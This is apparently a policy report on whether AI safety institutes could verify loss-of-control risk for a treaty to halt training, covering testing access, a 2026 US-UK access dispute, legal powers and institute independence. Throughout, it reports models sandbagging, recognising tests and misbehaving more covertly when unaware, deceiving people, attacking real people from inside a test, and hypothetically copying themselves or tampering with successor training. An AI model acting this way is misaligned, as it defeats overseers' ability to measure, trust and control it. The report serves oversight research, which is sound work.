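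Models can also mistake reality for a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. UK AISI cannot be certain when its agent understood that its actions were real. An agent that thought it was deceiving a fictional person is less alarming than one that knew the person existed, though the harm to the person would be the same. Testers might have only the transcript from which to judge what the agent believed.

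The Californian testers have a version of this problem with their model's suspiciously low score. UK AISI has tried two ways of detecting sandbagging: monitors that read a model's output, and probes that look for signs of deception in its internal activity. For small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a complex task with a larger model, both became less accurate. One likely reason is that genuine mistakes on hard tasks can look deliberate. The Californian testers could therefore run both methods and still not know whether the low score was deliberate.

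### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, assesses how well Anthropic answered these questions about its own models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

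They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

If the risk is low mainly because models are not yet capable enough, it will rise as they improve. If Anthropic's methods cannot detect the rise, the company could sincerely keep reporting low risk, and an institute using the same methods would agree. Their findings would then look the same as July's reassuring result, even though the risk had risen.

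Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. But Redwood Research, like METR, has doubts. It disputes Anthropic's argument from April that the company's assessment of Mythos Preview would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model.

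Evaluators can remain uncertain even with extensive access to a company's internal data. METR had such access for its study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other experts cannot easily check METR's interpretation.

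In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's February account of the same danger was even weaker, and METR (2026) found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR published its assessment of the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covered. In California, the model would have been used during those weeks to help build its successor. A trigger authority would have to either act on an earlier, rougher assessment or pause that work while it waited for the full one.

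### Would two institutes get the same result?

Other governments will trust a halt finding more if a second institute can reach it independently. The Network's joint testing exercises are the closest that institutes have come to practising this. In the exercise on AI agents, which UK AISI reported in July 2025, Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led those for cybersecurity. The Singapore-led part ran in nine languages and examined how well AI models judge the behaviour of agents. Participants were more interested in learning how to run such tests than in the models' results.

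UK AISI and CAISSI also published a joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. This shows that two institutes can agree on a method and a conclusion, but not whether they would have agreed if they had worked separately. A government that doubted a finding would want to know that.

The Network's July guidance gives many reasons why two institutes might get different results when testing the same model. A company or cloud provider may serve one institute a slightly degraded copy. One institute may let the model reason for longer, or leave the model's safeguards on. If the institutes use AI to grade the answers, their graders may apply different standards. A model's answers can also vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

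The method of counting can make a larger difference than any of these. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 30% of attempts. An institute that reports the average will publish 30%. One that gives the model ten attempts and counts any success as a pass will publish about 97%, if the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, but the first describes how reliably the model does the task and the second whether it can do it at all. A treaty threshold of 50% would halt training under the second method but not under the first.

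Under the guidance, evaluators should score all models in the same way, record their settings, keep full logs and check AI graders against human judgement. They should also improve a model's performance on one set of questions and report results on another, so that they do not tune their setup to the final test. With good records, the two institutes could quickly find out why they disagreed. But the guidance lets evaluators choose many of the settings to suit their purpose, and it does not cover agents or tendencies, so it would not resolve a disagreement about whether the Californian model deceived its testers.

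### Money and people

CAISSI has the most important models to test but relatively little money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts UK AISI's budget at around $80 million. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, employing 40 of them would use CAISSI's entire budget and leave nothing for computing.

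CAISI has also lost staff and lacks a permanent director. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

UK AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and its recent output suggests that it does a much broader range of work than CAISSI, with teams working on sabotage, monitoring, sandbox security and transcript analysis. But under a home-institute rule, the better-funded British institute would mostly have to accept American findings about American models.

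A budget eight times as large would not enable CAISI to make a halt finding. UK AISI has a budget that size, and it took three days to notice that agents in its own test were acting against real people. METR was uncertain even with extensive data from inside Anthropic. More staff and computing power would make capability tests stronger and faster, but they would help less in establishing how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, which is partly an unsolved scientific problem.

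### What would count as enough

Current methods are far from able to measure whether a model's risk exceeds a limit as low as Barten's 0.002% a year. Even if one test run could stand for a year of a model's use, evaluators would need about 150,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was below the limit. The runs would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave in them as it would outside testing.

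A more achievable standard would require institutes to show how often they are wrong. An independent team could train some models to hide a dangerous ability or pursue a hidden aim, and leave others unaltered. Two institutes would then examine all the models separately, without knowing which had been altered, and report within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. UK AISI has already used a similar exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

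To be 95% confident of missing fewer than one dangerous model in ten, an institute would have to catch 29 out of 29 dangerous models in a trial. It would need a similar record on harmless models, because an institute that called every model dangerous would also catch all 29. The two institutes should also agree on nearly every model. They would have to repeat the trial as models improved, because success with last year's models would be weak evidence that they could judge this year's.

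Institutes that passed might still miss the real danger, because a flaw that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Failing would be more conclusive, because governments would have little reason to trust a report that a model had no flaws if the institutes could not find even planted ones.

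## Can the institutes see models before they are released?

An institute that caught every planted flaw in a trial could still learn nothing about the Californian model, because the company has not released it and no federal law requires the company to give testers access.

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model just before its release. That is too late for a treaty whose purpose is to stop training, because by then the company has finished most of the training and may have used the model internally for months. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that some of the most severe dangers don't require a release. A misaligned model could run copies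 of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo benefits if others accept this argument, because it is preparing to work inside AI companies, but the point about timing is valid regardless.

Campaigners have taken up the same point. In a letter to the US Senate's leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for compulsory independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. They complained that companies had not been open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models.

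### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model.

| Level | What the tester can do | What it can reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that show up in the answers | Testers can try only a tiny share of possible questions |
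| Grey-box | Also see some internal activity and the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on chosen examples | Abilities that the model does not show when a tester simply asks | The company's design secrets may leak |
| White-box | See and alter all of the internal activity, and train the model towards a goal of the tester's choosing | Hidden abilities and bad tendencies that questioning can miss entirely | The greatest risk that someone reconstructs or steals the model |

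Testers can learn more from black-box access if the company cooperates. They can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and for a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise, they have to test the product that customers use, whose safeguards can hide the model's capabilities.

In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether black-box access was enough for an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) called it the minimum for an informative audit and argued that the results would reflect how the system behaves in practice. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more access.

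The case for deeper access has since grown stronger because some models recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 as it worked. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could only ask the model questions would have reported 13.2% without knowing that the true rate might be nearly double.

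Editing the written reasoning helps only if the model writes its suspicions down. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic used one technique that found signs of unstated test awareness in Mythos Preview 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Anthropic has also given a figure of about 29% for the same model, so the estimates vary greatly with the method and the tests. All of them required access to the model's internal activity, and an outside institute without that access could not have produced or checked them.

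In California, black-box testers would probably get the same suspiciously low score. With grey-box access, they could train the model briefly on examples of the task, and if its score jumped, it probably had the skill already. With white-box access, they could also suppress the internal signals linked to recognising a test and see whether the model did better. Together, these experiments would narrow the possible explanations, but neither would settle whether the model had underperformed on purpose.

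The testers would need the company's records as well as the model, because the records show the mismatch with the model's everyday work. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information that a company can share: the model's training data, how the company has set the model up, the results of internal tests, and the safeguards around the model. A company might share as little as a one-sentence confirmation that its own results do not contradict the testers', or as much as full reports and transcripts.

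The institutes also need enough time to test a model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most external evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the more obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a longer test, the company may keep changing the model.

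They recommend white-box access and comprehensive information when a model is a large step beyond its predecessors or when a decision about deploying it depends on the results. A halt finding meets both conditions. Deeper access also helps protect companies from false alarms, because a tester who can examine the cause of a strange result is less likely to mistake a bug for deception.

### The dispute of September and October 2026

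Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. UK AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 as a customer either, because Anthropic had made it available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to others.

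On 22 September, the day President Trump and Andy Burnham met at the United Nations in New York, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute.

The reason became public two days later, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models*, reports that a senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official added that the companies were American and that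 "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If that was the policy, it had not previously kept UK AISI out of Anthropic's tests.

The security concern may have been sincere. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the request came amid White House worries about the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models. A government might reasonably want to repair its own networks before a model that can break into them is shared more widely. But the same reasoning would apply to almost any model dangerous enough to justify a halt, so a government could use it to delay foreign testers when their work mattered most.

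On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times, American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models without getting into trouble with the administration. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain, which was preparing to push for international regulation.

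Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change and confirmed it on 12 October. Stan (2026) reports in *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

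He had good reason to be cautious. The White House had made a request, not an order, and the companies had been sharing their models voluntarily, so nobody had broken a law and Britain had nothing to appeal against. The gap was also longer than the 17 days between Politico's report and the reversal. For Mythos 5.1 it lasted at least 32 days, during which its developer could have come a good deal closer to training a successor.

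The White House also has stronger tools than a request. Earlier in the year, according to Stan, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An order like that would shut out most of an international body's inspectors, even if they worked only inside the company's offices in California.

### Who can demand access

The European Commission has the strongest of these powers already in force, and it can use them after an alert from its scientific panel. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents do not settle whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. For these evaluations, it can demand access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it then require measures up to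 a recall.

Enforcement of these powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on providers took effect. A provider that withholds documents, supplies misleading ones or refuses access to its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company that expected to lose its lead in a halt might prefer to pay even a fine that large.

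The larger weakness is that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore demand access to the Californian model from the day the company began selling it in Europe, but would probably have no right to examine it while only the company's own staff used it.

In the United States, members of Congress have made three proposals, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in who would test the models and when.

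Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards. It is the least prescriptive of the proposals, and its main sanction is the government's power to block a model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on independent organisations, but a company would need a government licence to release an advanced model. A company that refused access presumably couldn't get one. But licensing releases would give the government little power over a company that keeps its best model for itself, as the one in California does.

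The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, comes much closer to what a halt treaty needs. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could also require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

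The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency authority would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could order a halt but would not yet have evaluators inside the company to judge whether one was necessary.

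Any of the three would improve American oversight of American models. But a foreign institute would presumably still need Washington's permission to see the evidence, so a treaty would have to give foreign institutes the right to see it.

British law gives nobody the right to demand access to an unreleased model, and a company that refuses faces no penalty. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science ministry rather than a regulator with its own legal powers. Parliament could change that, but a British law would have most force over companies that develop models in Britain, such as London-based Google DeepMind. Britain's main threat against a Californian company would be to keep the company's products off the British market, which would matter little for a model the company was not selling to anyone.

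### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies backed Amodei's proposal for a voluntary alternative, embedded evaluators. These evaluators could watch a model develop over months, read internal records and ask engineers to explain odd results.

Less than a week later, on 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The letter sets five conditions:

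- Evaluators should be independent. An AI company must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence, apart from limited and temporary redactions.
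- The company should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including to data, tools, offices and private conversations with colleagues, but not to customers' sensitive data.

OpenAI's first attempt only partly meets these conditions. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and the planned investigations, but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

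Apollo Research and METR's work with OpenAI is still far more relevant to a halt than a pre-release test is. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that models do not attempt subversion even under strong tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. It can sample checkpoints and read monitoring records from that run.

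The restrictions would complicate a halt finding. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told evaluators working under similar terms that the model's test scores made no sense, they might have to leave that out of their public report and say only that the company had declined to confirm something. Goodfire's independence is also open to question because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

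Even generous access terms would not guarantee a useful evaluation. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. METR had extensive internal data in its work at Anthropic and was still uncertain. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also reports wide doubts about the science of evaluation and the field's independence.

Evaluators can more easily turn access into evidence when they know what they are trying to disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The Californian company might claim that its model had never misled anyone during internal use. Before anyone opened the records, the company and the evaluators would agree on what kind of record would refute the claim. The company could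 not easily reinterpret such a record if the evaluators found one. If they found none, they would still have to report how much of the archive they had searched.

Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A halt treaty could give the findings that influence, provided the evaluators' contracts allowed them to send unredacted evidence to the trigger authority. Otherwise the authority would have to decide based on a report that the company had edited.

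### Objections to deeper access

Companies worry most about theft. Charnock and colleagues accept that white-box access is the riskiest kind, because a skilled tester might use it to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. But testers can work through an interface that leaves the weights on the company's servers, or work at the company's offices. The company can also log everything they do, ban wireless connections from their devices and give them accounts that expire automatically. Other industries already handle sensitive inspections in similar ways.

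Testing on the company's own computers would also reduce the danger from the model itself. In UK AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people from inside a test, which gives companies fair reason to doubt that an outside institute can contain their models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when researchers asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Tests of more capable models therefore need strong containment wherever they take place, and an institute has no special advantage in providing it.

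Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators who visit several companies remember what they have seen and may unintentionally carry one company's methods to the next. Confidentiality agreements and separate teams for competing companies would help, though separate teams require more experts, who are already scarce. Disclosure also carries a financial risk in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property and that a government that discloses them may owe compensation. A treaty could limit that risk by sending the technical evidence only to the trigger authority and the conclusions to other governments.

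The US Constitution also restricts inspections, and a treaty cannot override it. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court has generally required officials to get a warrant before inspecting a business that refuses consent. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it attached conditions to address this problem. If an owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant, which can be based on a neutral inspection plan. If an owner refuses a challenge inspection, which another state demands because it suspects cheating, the government must get a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

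That difference should influence when a halt treaty gives inspectors access. A suspiciously low test score might not amount to probable cause, especially since training a deceptive model is not a crime. Inspectors would have a stronger legal basis if every training run above a fixed size led to an inspection, because they could then get an administrative warrant without showing that the company had done anything wrong. Congress could also make consent to inspection a condition of a licence to train, though companies might challenge that in court.

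Military models are the hardest case. The AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and no major power is likely to show foreign testers a model that it uses for intelligence or targeting. But if the treaty exempted military models too, a government could exempt its leading laboratory by giving it a defence contract. Losing control of a military model would also be at least as dangerous as losing control of a civilian one.

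One compromise would treat the training run and the military application separately. Foreign inspectors would confirm how much computing power the run used and examine the general-purpose model before the armed forces adapted it for secret work. Security-cleared testers from the home state would then run the loss-of-control tests and tell the trigger authority only whether the model had passed. Other governments would have to trust that answer, so the compromise would bring back the weakness of letting each institute judge its own country's models, though only at the secret stage.

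### A minimum access clause

Taken together, the 2026 dispute and the limits of existing law suggest that a halt treaty would need at least these terms:

1. A company must give notice before it starts any training run above the treaty's compute threshold. Testers may examine the model at agreed checkpoints during training, and again before the company uses it for its own research.
2. Testers get white-box access on the company's premises or through a secure interface, together with the model's raw reasoning and a version without refusal training. The weights stay where they are.
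3. Testers may read internal test results, incident reports and monitoring records, and question staff in private. The company may not punish anyone who answers.
4. Testers have 20 business days for a full assessment and send the trigger authority a preliminary report after five. The company keeps an unaltered copy of the version under test.
5. At least two institutes take part, one of them from another signatory state, and both send their evidence to the trigger authority without redactions by the company.
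6. No government may delay the testers while it conducts its own review, and each must exempt them from export controls that would keep foreign nationals away from the model.
7. If a company or its government blocks access for more than five business days, the company must stop training the model and using it internally until the testers get in.

The preliminary report matters because a full assessment can appear months after the date it covers, as METR's assessment of Anthropic's July models did. Five days would be too short to establish deception, but might be long enough to decide whether the company should stop using the model while the testers finish.

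The US government would probably object most to the ban on government delays, because it would outlaw what the White House did in September. Negotiators might offer a head start of a few days so that American agencies could repair their systems first. They could hardly offer more, since a model that does most of its company's research might help train its replacement before a long review ends. The same terms would have to provide access to Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese government might find them just as hard to accept.

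## Are the institutes independent of their governments?

Suppose the treaty gave CAISI all of that access, and its staff concluded that the Californian model had deliberately misled its testers. The staff work for the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business. Their superiors could order them to keep the conclusion secret, and under present law they would probably have to obey.

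A government can influence its institute by choosing which dangers the institute looks for and by controlling what happens to the results. The institutes' name changes relate mostly to the choice of dangers, while the American centre's troubles in 2026 show how a government can control what happens to the results.

### What the new names changed

When Britain launched its institute in November 2023, the founding document listed loss of control among the risks it would study. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". He added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and promised closer work with the national security agencies. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of serious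 risks, and left out loss of control.

Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. This was true of its work on loss of control. UK AISI published its self-replication tests that spring and launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July. Its sabotage tests and its November 2026 letter to the prime minister came later.

The American changes went further. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. Biden's executive order on AI, signed days earlier, listed the possibility of a model permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" as one sign that it needed government attention. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center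 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and announced that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which lists the centre's official tasks on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for hidden behaviour in foreign models. The page does not list loss of control. The words "such as" mean that other risks could be included, but it is hard to call a danger demonstrable when nobody has yet seen it in full. A slide that NIST (2026) presented in March lists the centre's priorities as adoption of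 American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries.

One of the centre's tasks is to represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This would conflict directly with the job Barten has in mind, because under a conditional halt treaty the centre would have to make a finding that let other countries insist on stopping American training.

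The centre got its third name after an executive order of 29 September 2026 made "super intelligence" (SI) the government's term for AI. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its listed tasks stayed the same apart from the new term.

Its staff have nevertheless kept working on failures of control. In October the centre and two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary advice for developers and testers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. Actions that an attacker induced do not count. The ten practices include limiting agents' access to networks, watching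 for channels through which a model could copy its weights, and notifying the government after an incident.

The Californian model's false explanation might well qualify as a control incident, since it undermined the people checking the model. But the advice covers what companies should do after single incidents. It doesn't ask CAISSI to judge whether such incidents mean loss of control is near. A later Commerce Secretary could also drop the work without any change in the law.

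### The American centre in 2026

In April Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director and held the post for four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising where he used to work. A government could reasonably worry about a director testing the models of a recent employer, but the usual remedy is to keep him out of decisions about that company. Dismissing Burns instead showed his successors how little security the job offers.

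Chris Fall took over later that month and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives no reason for his departure, though an official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only three weeks earlier, also took over the centre. It still had no permanent head in November.

The centre's agreements with companies were also unstable. In May it announced testing deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the new terms reflected the Commerce Secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then deleted a web page about the new deals without explanation.

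In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. The centre could still test models and share its results within government. The officials gave the instruction because they were concerned about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some detailed results would help an attacker, but the officials could have removed those details instead of stopping the reports altogether.

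Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and show how Chinese models compare with American ones. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick to justify the dismissals and the blocked reports. He also complained that the centre no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although studying both was one of its tasks under Trump's own AI plan.

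The centre has still published assessments since the June instruction. NIST's list of announcements includes the October advice, the joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, which is open for comment until February 2027. It also includes an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which its developer released in mid-June. Both assessments are of a rival's models. A trigger authority that reported publicly on Chinese models and privately on American ones would not last long in a treaty with China.

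In the autumn, the centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News worry that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement may be harder to challenge than a formal one, because there may be no order for Congress or a court to examine.

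### A secret framework and a voluntary accord

The June executive order also moved an important judgement away from the centre. It directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before release.

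Officials finished the framework by early August. It is voluntary and measures hacking ability, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details, and that outsiders did not know whether any foreign government would get early access. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the White House later declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

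Some of this secrecy is sensible, because developers who knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass, and a detailed test of hacking skill might help hackers. Those reasons do not apply to the pass mark or the procedure. If the British and Chinese governments do not know what score counts as dangerous for an American model, they cannot tell whether the US government applied the same standard to every company.

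The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres take no money from AI developers, but they depend on the government, and the Defense Department would choose them. The proposal would therefore make the results more independent of companies than of the White House.

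On the same day as the September order, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". In early December Reuters reported that six of the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by the end of January.

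Auditors could find problems that CAISSI lacks the staff and access to find. But the companies would hire the auditors, and as of November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the commitments. The accord could therefore give a future trigger authority another source of evidence, but it does not make CAISSI any more independent.

### Would closeness to the president help?

According to ABC News, some people welcome the new link with the White House because they think it could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money, under a president who has mostly left AI alone.

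The US centre, CAISI, had apparently tested the model only days before the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that these tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the government or the companies has to listen to CAISI. UK AISI also lacks regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer thinks the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does.

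This argument is strong for an adviser, since advice that never reaches the president is useless, but weaker for a trigger authority. If a treaty gave the centre's finding legal effect, the finding would matter without the president's attention. The centre would then need enough independence to make the finding even while the president was on the phone to the company's chief executive. Funding that depends on closeness to the president can also disappear after a disagreement.

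### What the law protects

No statute protects the findings of either institute. The Commerce Department set up the American centre and has renamed it twice without a vote in Congress. British ministers created UK AISI inside the science ministry, and they could merge or close it by administrative decision. In 2024 Kyle promised a law to make it a more independent arm's-length body, but Parliament has not passed one.

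Staff in both countries have some individual protection, but it covers little of what they would need to issue a halt finding. The British Civil Service Code forbids officials to mislead ministers, Parliament or others, or to disclose official information without authority. A minister therefore could not properly order UK AISI to declare a dangerous model safe, but could tell it not to publish. American whistleblower law protects federal employees who reveal a substantial and specific danger to public safety, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. Classified test results would fall under these exceptions, and results full of a company's trade secrets might too.

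Congress has considered establishing the American centre in law. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to none in June. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and Roll Call (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. It also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST, perhaps to become a separate agency within the Commerce Department.

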